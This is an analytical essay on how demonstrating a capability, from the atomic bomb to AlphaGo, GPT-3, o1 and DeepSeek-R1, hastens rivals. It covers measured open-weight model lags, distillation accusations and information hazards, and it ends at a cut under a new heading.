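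The strong claim, that proof saved more time than espionage did, is unproven. It requires that a Soviet Union with spies but no Hiroshima would have got its bomb after 1951 or 1952. That seems unlikely if the Americans had tested their bomb in secret, because Stalin would have heard about the test from Fuchs. Even if he had hesitated for a year, he could still have had a bomb by about 1950. If the Americans had never built a bomb, a Soviet one by 1952 seems very unlikely, and the strong claim would probably be right. But in that case Soviet spies would also have had no working bomb design to steal, and that design was the most valuable thing they took.

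## 2016 to mid-2024: AI results shown before rivals could repeat them

The effect on the Soviet Union of knowing that an atomic bomb worked is hard to measure, because its spies were helping at the same time. Between 2016 and mid-2024, AI companies several times showed a result that no rival could yet repeat, and theft seems to have played little or no part in what the rivals did next. But the effect of these demonstrations is also hard to isolate, because the companies often published part of the method with the result, and some rivals had started work before they saw it. Of the four best-known cases, the language model GPT-3 is the best evidence that a demonstration alone can speed up rivals, though the size of the effect is a rough guess.

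### AlphaGo and China's plan of July 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, by three games to none. The matches showed the general public that a machine could beat the best players, but specialists learned little from them about how to build such a program, because DeepMind had already described its method in the journal *Nature* before the first match. According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat.

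On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, released a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Many commentators connected the plan to AlphaGo's defeat of Ke. CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017), an article on the website of a Washington think tank, compared AlphaGo to Sputnik, the satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. The investor Kai-Fu Lee made the comparison famous in a book, excerpted in TVO's *China's Sputnik moment*. South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* makes the strongest claim, that Ke's defeat "spurred China into a concerted, state-directed effort to catch up."

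The direct evidence for this is thin. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* reports that two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. The professors were in a position to know, but the newspaper did not name them, and "played a role" is a much weaker claim than the South China Morning Post's.

The dates also count against the idea that Ke's match prompted the plan. A translation of China's State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) gives its completion date as 8 July, about six weeks after Ke lost. The plan covers everything from voice recognition to Arctic robots and military security. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explains that officials had to reach consensus across a complex bureaucracy and included some passages only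 to placate colleagues. Six weeks is hardly enough for that kind of bargaining, so the drafting almost certainly began before Ke's match. Lee's defeat came 16 months before the plan, so it had much more time to influence the drafting. Creemers and colleagues do not say when the drafting began, so their account cannot settle whether either match prompted it.

Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo, Graham Webster and Elsa Kania translated China's 2017 AI plan in full and explained it without mentioning AlphaGo. Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, saw it as a product of central planning. Chinese leaders since Deng Xiaoping had looked to science and technology to make a poor country more productive, and the AI plan continued that effort. Triolo and Webster pointed to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant. Kania emphasized national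 defense and competition with other countries. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before officials set any targets.

None of this rules out an effect from AlphaGo. Creemers and colleagues wrote less than two weeks after the plan came out and were mainly interested in its contents. Most plausibly, AlphaGo helped officials who already wanted an AI program get attention and money for it. It may have made the plan more ambitious or brought it forward by some months, but China would probably have had an AI plan anyway.

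The plan also differed from the work of Stalin's Special Committee, which had one weapon to build and could take what it needed from other ministries. In his part of the analysis, titled "Not a Moonshot," Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, with little explanation of how to achieve the goals except by spending money. One reason may be that AlphaGo had not shown most of those goals to be feasible. For example, the planners hoped AI would hold down the cost of health care in an aging country, and a program's win at Go is weak evidence that it can.

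### GPT-3: a published method that few could use

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model, which is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but worked in broadly the same way. The paper described GPT-3's design, but OpenAI withheld the trained parameters and its training software. That January it had also published its "scaling laws," which described how language models improve, quite predictably, as developers add computing power, data and parameters.

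A rival therefore had most of the method, and the main idea was simply to build a much bigger model. If it still took rivals a long time, they must have lacked something else. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study from 2022, the researcher Ben Cottier tried to find out what. He counted as "GPT-3-like" any model of this general type whose training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, and estimated when each developer had one:

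| Model | Developer | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Finished training in December 2020 | 7 | Better |
| HyperClova | Naver, a South Korean internet company | Announced in May 2021 | 12 | Perhaps as good |
| PaLM | Google | Finished training around November 2021 | 18 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Published in May 2022 | 23 | About as good |

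Meta was the only one of these developers that set out to copy GPT-3. Its model, OPT-175B, was the first of this kind that outside researchers could download, with Meta's approval. Cottier has since said that he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication if he were starting the project now. If he is right, even Meta had not quite managed to copy GPT-3 after two years, with the published design and plenty of money.

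Most groups were held back mainly by a lack of computing power, and then by a lack of engineers who knew how to train models of this size. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, though he thought the true figure could be from $15 million to $130 million. Meta spent about $6 million on its version, with 11 people to OpenAI's 25. It had newer chips, up to six times as efficient, and could train large models with free software that had not existed when OpenAI did the work.

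Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that a top laboratory could have trained an equivalent model for about $2 million by May 2022. A team of four with much less experience would have needed about $10 million, because it would have wasted more on failed attempts and used its chips less efficiently. He was 85% confident that in the first two years no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had built such a model on its own.

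EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried to reproduce GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, let the group use its chips for free, partly to test them. In early 2022 EleutherAI finished a model with 20 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 has. Sid Black, one of its main developers, told Cottier that the team would probably have succeeded with more chips, but on reflection he put the chance that it had the necessary skill at 40 to 50%.

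DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier concluded that they were delayed because they did not appreciate how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how reliably bigger models would be better. In terms of the earlier rule that a government should build a bomb if pV > C, Google could easily afford C but had set p and V too low, so proof could change its mind. EleutherAI already believed in the project but could not afford C, and proof would not change its budget.

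### How far GPT-3 hurried DeepMind and Google

*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), another part of the same study, gives a best guess that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work on large language models by six months. Cottier's 90% range runs from one month to 18. He began by asking how much earlier GPT-3 had appeared than experts would have expected, and combined three answers:

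- The average trend in computing power for language models pointed to a model of GPT-3's size 25 months later. He gave this a weight of 0.3.
- The largest models usually run well ahead of the average. Allowing for that, GPT-3 was only two months early. He gave this a weight of 0.5.
- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. He gave this a weight of 0.2.

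(0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12) ≈ 11 months

He then cut the figure to six, partly because the leading laboratories had grown more interested in language models since 2018. The estimate is less firm than the arithmetic makes it look, because he gave the most weight to the two-month figure, which he got from a rough look at a graph and called less rigorous than the 25-month one.

The testimony he collected supports the same conclusion but is also mixed. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, said that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, months before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push." So DeepMind would have built something like Gopher eventually, but GPT-3 helped people inside the company argue for doing it sooner. A former Google engineer thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering rather than a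 surprise.

Rivals may have responded to the proof that GPT-3 worked or to the details in the paper. The public reaction suggests that showing what a model can do has an effect of its own. OpenAI had deliberately written the paper to avoid hype, and it met with "remarkably little interest from researchers," according to *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. For about six weeks after the paper came out, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their eventual peak. Then people with early access posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working software, and searches rose sharply within days.

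Cottier ranks this publicity as the most important factor in speeding the spread of such models, ahead of free computing power and free software. He is much less sure that it changed decisions at DeepMind and Google, whose researchers might have been persuaded by the paper itself or heard about GPT-3 privately before its release. Still, GPT-3 is the closest AI case to Norbert Wiener's argument about the bomb, because rivals had known the main idea since January 2020 and could afford to try it, and the biggest new thing they learned was that it worked.

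### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from the chain's sequence. Every two years they test their methods in a contest called CASP. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won by a much larger margin in late 2020, as *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of methods for drug discovery, notes. DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at the contest's conference but did not yet publish the full method.

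A group under David Baker at the University of Washington set to work on a rival. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from DeepMind's presentation:

- Feed the network the aligned sequences of related proteins directly, rather than statistics that researchers have computed from them.
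- Use attention, a technique that helps a network relate amino acids far apart on the chain, in place of an older technique that concentrates on near neighbors.
- Process the sequence and a map of distances between amino acids on two parallel tracks, and pass information back and forth between them.
- Adjust the positions of the atoms directly, using a type of network that handles a molecule consistently however it is rotated.
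- Train everything as one system, using errors in the final structure to correct every layer of the network.

This was much more than proof that the problem could be solved. Like the Smyth Report, it showed skilled readers which routes had worked but left out the engineering. Baek and colleagues had to try many arrangements to find out how to connect the parts. They first built a two-track network, which did considerably better than their earlier method, trRosetta. Then they added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates, so the network could work on the sequence, the distances and the shape at the same time. AlphaFold 2 worked on the shape only after finishing with the other two. The three-track version, RoseTTAFold, was the best they tested.

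On the proteins from the 2020 contest, RoseTTAFold clearly beat the leading entries other than AlphaFold 2, but it was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues, who describe its accuracy as "approaching" DeepMind's, suspected that weaker hardware explained part of the gap. Their graphics cards did not have enough memory to train on large proteins, so they trained the network on pieces with a total length of 260 amino acids. DeepMind had reported using several processors for days on a single prediction. After a search for related proteins that took about an hour and a half, one version of RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on a single card for a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids.

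Baek and colleagues used RoseTTAFold to solve four protein structures from X-ray data that researchers had failed to solve with existing models. Models from trRosetta had not been accurate enough for any of the four. In a continuous blind test between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold also outperformed all other participating prediction servers on 69 medium and hard proteins.

So the group had a working rival system less than six months after DeepMind's presentation. *Science* published the group's paper on 15 July 2021, the same day *Nature* published DeepMind's full method.

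Few other groups could have done this. Baker's group had placed second to AlphaFold 2 in the contest, so it already had the people and the software it had developed over years. A public database supplied the known structures for training. Baker's group would surely have kept improving trRosetta if DeepMind had never entered. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a later review, describes RoseTTAFold as inspired by AlphaFold but distinct in design.

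Knowing that DeepMind had succeeded probably helped Baek and colleagues to persist. When an arrangement failed, they could assume that they had combined the ideas badly, since DeepMind had made the same ideas work. But they knew which ideas to combine only because DeepMind had told them. The case is good evidence that a capable rival can get close without the full method, but we can infer little from it about what the rival could have done with only the contest scores.

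### Sora and the Chinese video models

In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, a model that makes realistic video from a written description. OpenAI published sample videos and a short technical report that gave the general design, a diffusion transformer, but not the details. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears, and a transformer is the type of network that GPT-3 uses. OpenAI did not release Sora to the public until December.

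Chinese developers had similar systems within weeks or months. The table draws on two 2024 Caixin Global articles, *China's Kuaishou Looks to Cash In on AI-Powered Video Generation* and *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text*. The dates come from summaries that Caixin labels as AI-generated, but other reports confirm the date for Kling.

| Date in 2024 | System | Developer | Longest video, according to the developer |
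|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Dreamina | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | 6 seconds |
| Late April | Vidu | Tsinghua University and the startup Shengshu Technology | 16 seconds |
| 6 June | Kling | Kuaishou, a short-video platform | 2 minutes |

Kling was the first model that looked like a match for Sora. The journalist Zeyi Yang got access by downloading one of Kuaishou's apps, and Yang (2024), in *China Report*, called it the first text-to-video model that the public could test freely. According to TechNode's *Kuaishou's text-to-video model Kling introduces new short video generation feature* (2024), more than 500,000 people had applied to use it by early July, and it had made seven million videos. Nobody outside OpenAI could compare the two systems properly because Sora was still closed. Kuaishou (2024) announced that Kling could simulate the physical world, but also warned users that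 it might show the wrong number of puppies if they asked for ten on a beach.

These developers responded so quickly that most of them must have started before February. According to Caixin's timeline, Sora sparked Chinese companies' interest in developing their own versions, but ByteDance showed its model only about six weeks later, which is very little time to collect data, train a model and prepare it for users.

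Kuaishou had four months at most, which is possible but fast. In Caixin Global's *Exclusive Interview With Kuaishou's Koling* (2025), Wan Pengfei, who led Kling's technical team, said that the company had followed video generation from early on and had recognized its commercial potential. (The English version of the interview mistakenly dates Kling's launch to June 2023, before Sora, instead of June 2024.) Wan had an obvious interest in not looking like an imitator, but his account is believable because Kuaishou ran a video platform with more than 600 million active users and had good reason to be working on video generation already.

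Sora may still have changed what Kuaishou did. Kling's design resembles Sora's, and a company weighing several designs would naturally have preferred the one OpenAI had just shown to work. Kuaishou may also have given the team more chips and staff after its managers saw the sample videos. Wan's remarks do not establish either, and an outsider cannot tell whether Sora sped up the project or it would have finished in June 2024 anyway.

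## September 2024 to today: how soon rivals match a demonstrated AI capability

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published scores, graphs and a few examples of the model's reasoning, but did not explain how it had trained the model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. R1 scored about as well as o1 on many of the same tests. The first rival to GPT-3 had taken seven months to appear, although OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's method.

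### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Language models do better on hard problems if they write out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which rewards for good results make a model more likely to repeat whatever led to them.

Two graphs in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plot o1's score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. The score rises steadily with the computing power used for the model's reinforcement learning and with the amount it uses to think about each problem. Until then, developers had mostly improved their models by making them bigger and training them on more text, so the second graph showed rivals a new way to use their chips.

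GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 9% of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, and o1 solved 74%. When o1 made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program ranked them, it solved 93%.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the model's unedited thoughts without showing them to the public, and it also cited "competitive advantage." But it published several full examples from o1-preview, the early version it released that day. Readers could see the model correct its mistakes and try new approaches, but not how OpenAI had trained it to do so. Outside researchers were soon discussing at least four hypotheses about the training.

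### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from V3-Base, its own large language model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the training. The model wrote answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A simple program then checked whether each answer was right, by comparing it with the known solution or running the code, and whether the model's reasoning was in the required format. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning to imitate.

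To turn these checks into training, DeepSeek used a technique called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same problem several times, and each answer gets a score based on how its reward compares with the group's:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning behind the right answer more likely. If all four answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The technique therefore works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

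R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company describes how it made the more usable R1 in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
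3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the best, added examples of other tasks such as translation, and trained on the mixture of about 800,000 samples.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time to all kinds of requests, with rewards for being helpful and harmless.

According to a Nature Asia press release, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the mathematics test and R1 scored 79.8%. So DeepSeek got nearly all of R1's mathematical ability from the simplest part of its method.

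### How close R1 came to o1

The table compares first-attempt scores. OpenAI reported the first two columns in September 2024. DeepSeek reported the other two, which cover R1 and a later version of o1 dated 17 December.

| Test | o1-preview | o1, September | o1, December | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
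| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% |

R1 matched the December o1 in mathematics, came close in programming and trailed it in science. By DeepSeek's account, R1 was therefore roughly equal to a model that was five weeks old.

Independent tests were less favorable to R1. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the programmer and author Raschka (2026) used a general index of AI ability to measure how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lagged behind closed ones. He matched each open-weight model to the first public closed model that scored at least as high. For R1, that was o1-preview, which OpenAI had released 130 days earlier. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not fully catch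 up, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. R1 had clearly reproduced the main result, that reinforcement learning could produce long and useful reasoning, but it probably had not matched o1 in everything.

### Why R1 took only 130 days

DeepSeek was already working on similar problems when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It had published GRPO that February in a paper on teaching a model mathematics. On 20 November, 69 days after the announcement, DeepSeek released a preview of R1 that it said matched o1-preview in mathematics. It would have had very little time to do that from scratch. In January 2025 Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had no reason to exaggerate a rival's originality, so his remark is good evidence.

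That same month, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. OpenAI did not publish the evidence.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In the supplement, the company says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. It concedes that some of those web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also told the reviewers R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could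 not rule out copying, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that the method probably worked without it.

DeepSeek's answer is convincing about how its models learned to reason. OpenAI had hidden o1's full chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not have collected them in bulk, and R1-Zero's training method did not need them. Text from OpenAI's models could still have made V3-Base a better starting point.

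Guo and colleagues credited o1 as the first model to improve results by lengthening its chain of thought. They also described two failed experiments, one that rewarded individual steps of the reasoning and one that searched through a tree of possible steps. Outsiders had suspected that o1 used methods like these. OpenAI had not disclosed which method worked when it announced o1, but DeepSeek knew from o1, even after each failure, that some method did.

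Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Its method was similarly simple, and Moonshot made similar claims about matching o1. Neither company could have copied the other's announcement. The coincidence could mean that both took o1 as a signal to start, or that both were following the same published research.

Trying was also cheap. Scientific American gives the cost of training R1 as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Those figures leave out salaries and probably most of the failed experiments, but DeepSeek was still risking far less money than Stalin had. Under the rule pV > C, a company with a suitable base model should try an idea this cheap even if it thinks success is unlikely. DeepSeek would probably have tried it before long even without o1. Most likely, DeepSeek's earlier work made R1 possible and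 o1 brought it forward by some months, though nobody has produced an estimate like Cottier's for GPT-3.

### The mathematics gold medals of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, gave rivals another clear target. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The contest's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired former medalists to mark its own.

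Both companies had been working toward gold for some time, and Google had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier with a different system, so it did not build its gold-medal system in two days. This was parallel development, in which rivals reach the same result from work they began before either saw the other's.

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, the first open-weight model claimed to meet the same standard, on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had said little about its method except that it used reinforcement learning and more computing power while the model worked on a problem. A program cannot check a proof by looking at the final answer, a difficulty DeepSeek had not faced with R1. DeepSeek therefore trained one model to grade proofs, added a check that the faults the grader reported were real, and used the grades as rewards for a model that wrote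 proofs.

DeepSeek reported that its model also solved five of the six problems. But the problems had been public for four months by then, whereas OpenAI and Google had tested their models on new ones. DeepSeek had also been building mathematical models since before o1, so the 131 days don't measure influence any better than R1's 130 days do.

### Measured lags in 2026

Several organizations now estimate how far open-weight or Chinese models trail the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, also covers narrower tests. In the US government, CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. Britain's AI Security Institute gave its first public estimate for hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier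 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Date | Source | Models and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
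| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 175 days |

The Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) makes the GLM series, and Moonshot makes Kimi. Amazon Ergo was the leading American open-weight model when Raschka published his figures on 3 December.

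Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro put it about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance and included some that were not public. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, so that

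chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On this scale V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on public mathematics contests, almost level with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. But on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests more generally and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

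The British estimates of the lag also vary by type of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a long simulated attack. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. The institute gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

An older case shows how much the estimated lag depends on the measure used. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, 71 days behind the frontier. On WeirdML, however, the model had only just reached the level of GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old.

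The same disagreement followed the announcement of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's recent flagship model, Opus 4.8, in a popular comparison of text answers. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. The testers gave the model 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 could not use any of them to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. The results were preliminary and covered only one field, but they are good evidence that a rival can catch up in conversation and still be well behind in a skill that matters to governments.

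Matching a score is also different from making a useful product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but R1's main achievement was its exam results.

The newest estimates differ widely. Raschka's 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the shortest reported, but it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, warns that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. It cites a different general index, on which the best American model scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47. That index had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models.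 Together, these estimates suggest that open-weight models usually trail by three to eight months, with no clear trend since 2025. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations have repeatedly put Chinese models months behind, while Americans have kept describing China as catching up.

### Learning from a rival's product

Rivals may be this fast partly because they can learn from a model's answers, which had no equivalent for the atomic bomb. When a company sells access to a model, a rival can send it thousands of questions, collect the answers and train its own model on them.

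DeepSeek has shown how well distillation works, using its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* describes six smaller models that the company released alongside R1, which it made by training existing open-weight models on samples prepared with R1. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. That model scored 47% on the AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 73%. The distilled model could learn from reasoning that R1 had already found by trial and error.

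American developers say rivals do this to them on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said that MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges, had switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. That month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models.

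If Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right, a new release can help a rival almost at once. But the accusers have a commercial interest and hold the records that would settle the matter. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. There is also some reason for doubt in DeepSeek's case, because Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to it, far fewer than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek had used in one stage of training R1. Those exchanges could still be valuable, since Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

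A company that copies a model by training on its answers can learn only from the answers it gets. That might explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at conversation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this kind of copying, called distillation, as a reason. The American models in the joint British and American tests ran with some of their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. A company that bought answers from the public versions would presumably have got fewer examples of working attacks. This is only a guess, because Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking skills.

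Developers are now making distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Tom's Hardware says Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and cites a report that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek. The United States has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Because two causes are changing at once, as with espionage and uranium in the Soviet case, it would not by itself show that Chinese models had depended on copying if they now fell further behind.

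### Why a short lag does not prove influence

In April 2026 two American companies reached the same milestone in hacking. The AI Security Institute had built "The Last Ones," a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's full simulations.

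OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, within weeks of the first public news of Mythos Preview's results. Developing a frontier model takes many months, so OpenAI must have done nearly all the work before it could have learned anything from those results. The two companies almost certainly developed their models in parallel, using similar methods and similar amounts of computing power, and the short gap is therefore not evidence of rapid imitation.

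The influence of a demonstration is how much sooner a rival succeeds because of it. The lag is the time between the demonstration and the rival's success. Suppose a company starts a 15-month project in January, and a competitor shows the same result in December. The company finishes the following March, as planned. The lag is about three months, but the influence is zero. By contrast, the Soviet bomb came four years after Hiroshima, but Hiroshima probably brought it forward by years.

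The averages are even harder to interpret. If two companies improve at the same rate and one started four months later, it will stay four months behind, even if it never looks at the other's work. The lag would be the same if it copied everything four months late. Release dates add more uncertainty because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may reach a score privately long before they publish it.

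Evidence that a rival changed its plans after a demonstration would be more useful than another measurement of the lag. The Soviet case has such evidence in Stalin's decree, and the GPT-3 case has it in Geoffrey Irving's testimony that the model gave DeepMind a push. The R1 paper credits o1, but this is weaker evidence because it does not show that DeepSeek moved people or chips after seeing OpenAI's graphs.

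Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts in July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview did. By then four closed models had finished it, the best in seven of ten attempts. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether the company saw the April results and trained K3 harder on such tasks, or whether K3 improved at hacking as it improved at programming.

A purer case of a result known without its method may have begun in December 2026. According to *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies significantly threatened systems that protect sensitive information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged organizations to change their encryption as soon as possible. The head of Cloudflare, an internet security company, said he had been briefed but could not give all the details. Norbert Wiener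 thought a codebreaker most needs to know that a message has a meaning, and codebreakers everywhere now have reason to think there is a weakness to find. But they have much less than the proof Hiroshima gave, because nobody has publicly broken a code and, according to a second government statement, recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat."

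## Whether withholding an AI capability would slow rivals

The American government's encryption warning told codebreakers where to look, though it revealed no method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Drawing attention to a powerful idea can increase the danger even when the idea is already public, because an adversary would otherwise have to search for the best of countless ways to do harm.

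Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from details such as a weapon blueprint, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a skilled person can develop without the details. He adds that just showing that a nuclear bomb is possible can make others more likely to succeed in building one. An AI company that worries about rivals may therefore want to hide its results as well as its methods, as the Franck committee considered doing with the bomb.

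Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. This happened to the Americans in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that they had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

Secrets may also leak faster as a leader gets further ahead. Bostrom suggests that a state may be unable to hide more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. If so, inventing faster brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner without increasing the state's lead, and a state that is already safely ahead might do better to advance slowly. This is an argument for slower development, not for developing just as fast and hiding the results.

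### What a developer could do with a longer lead

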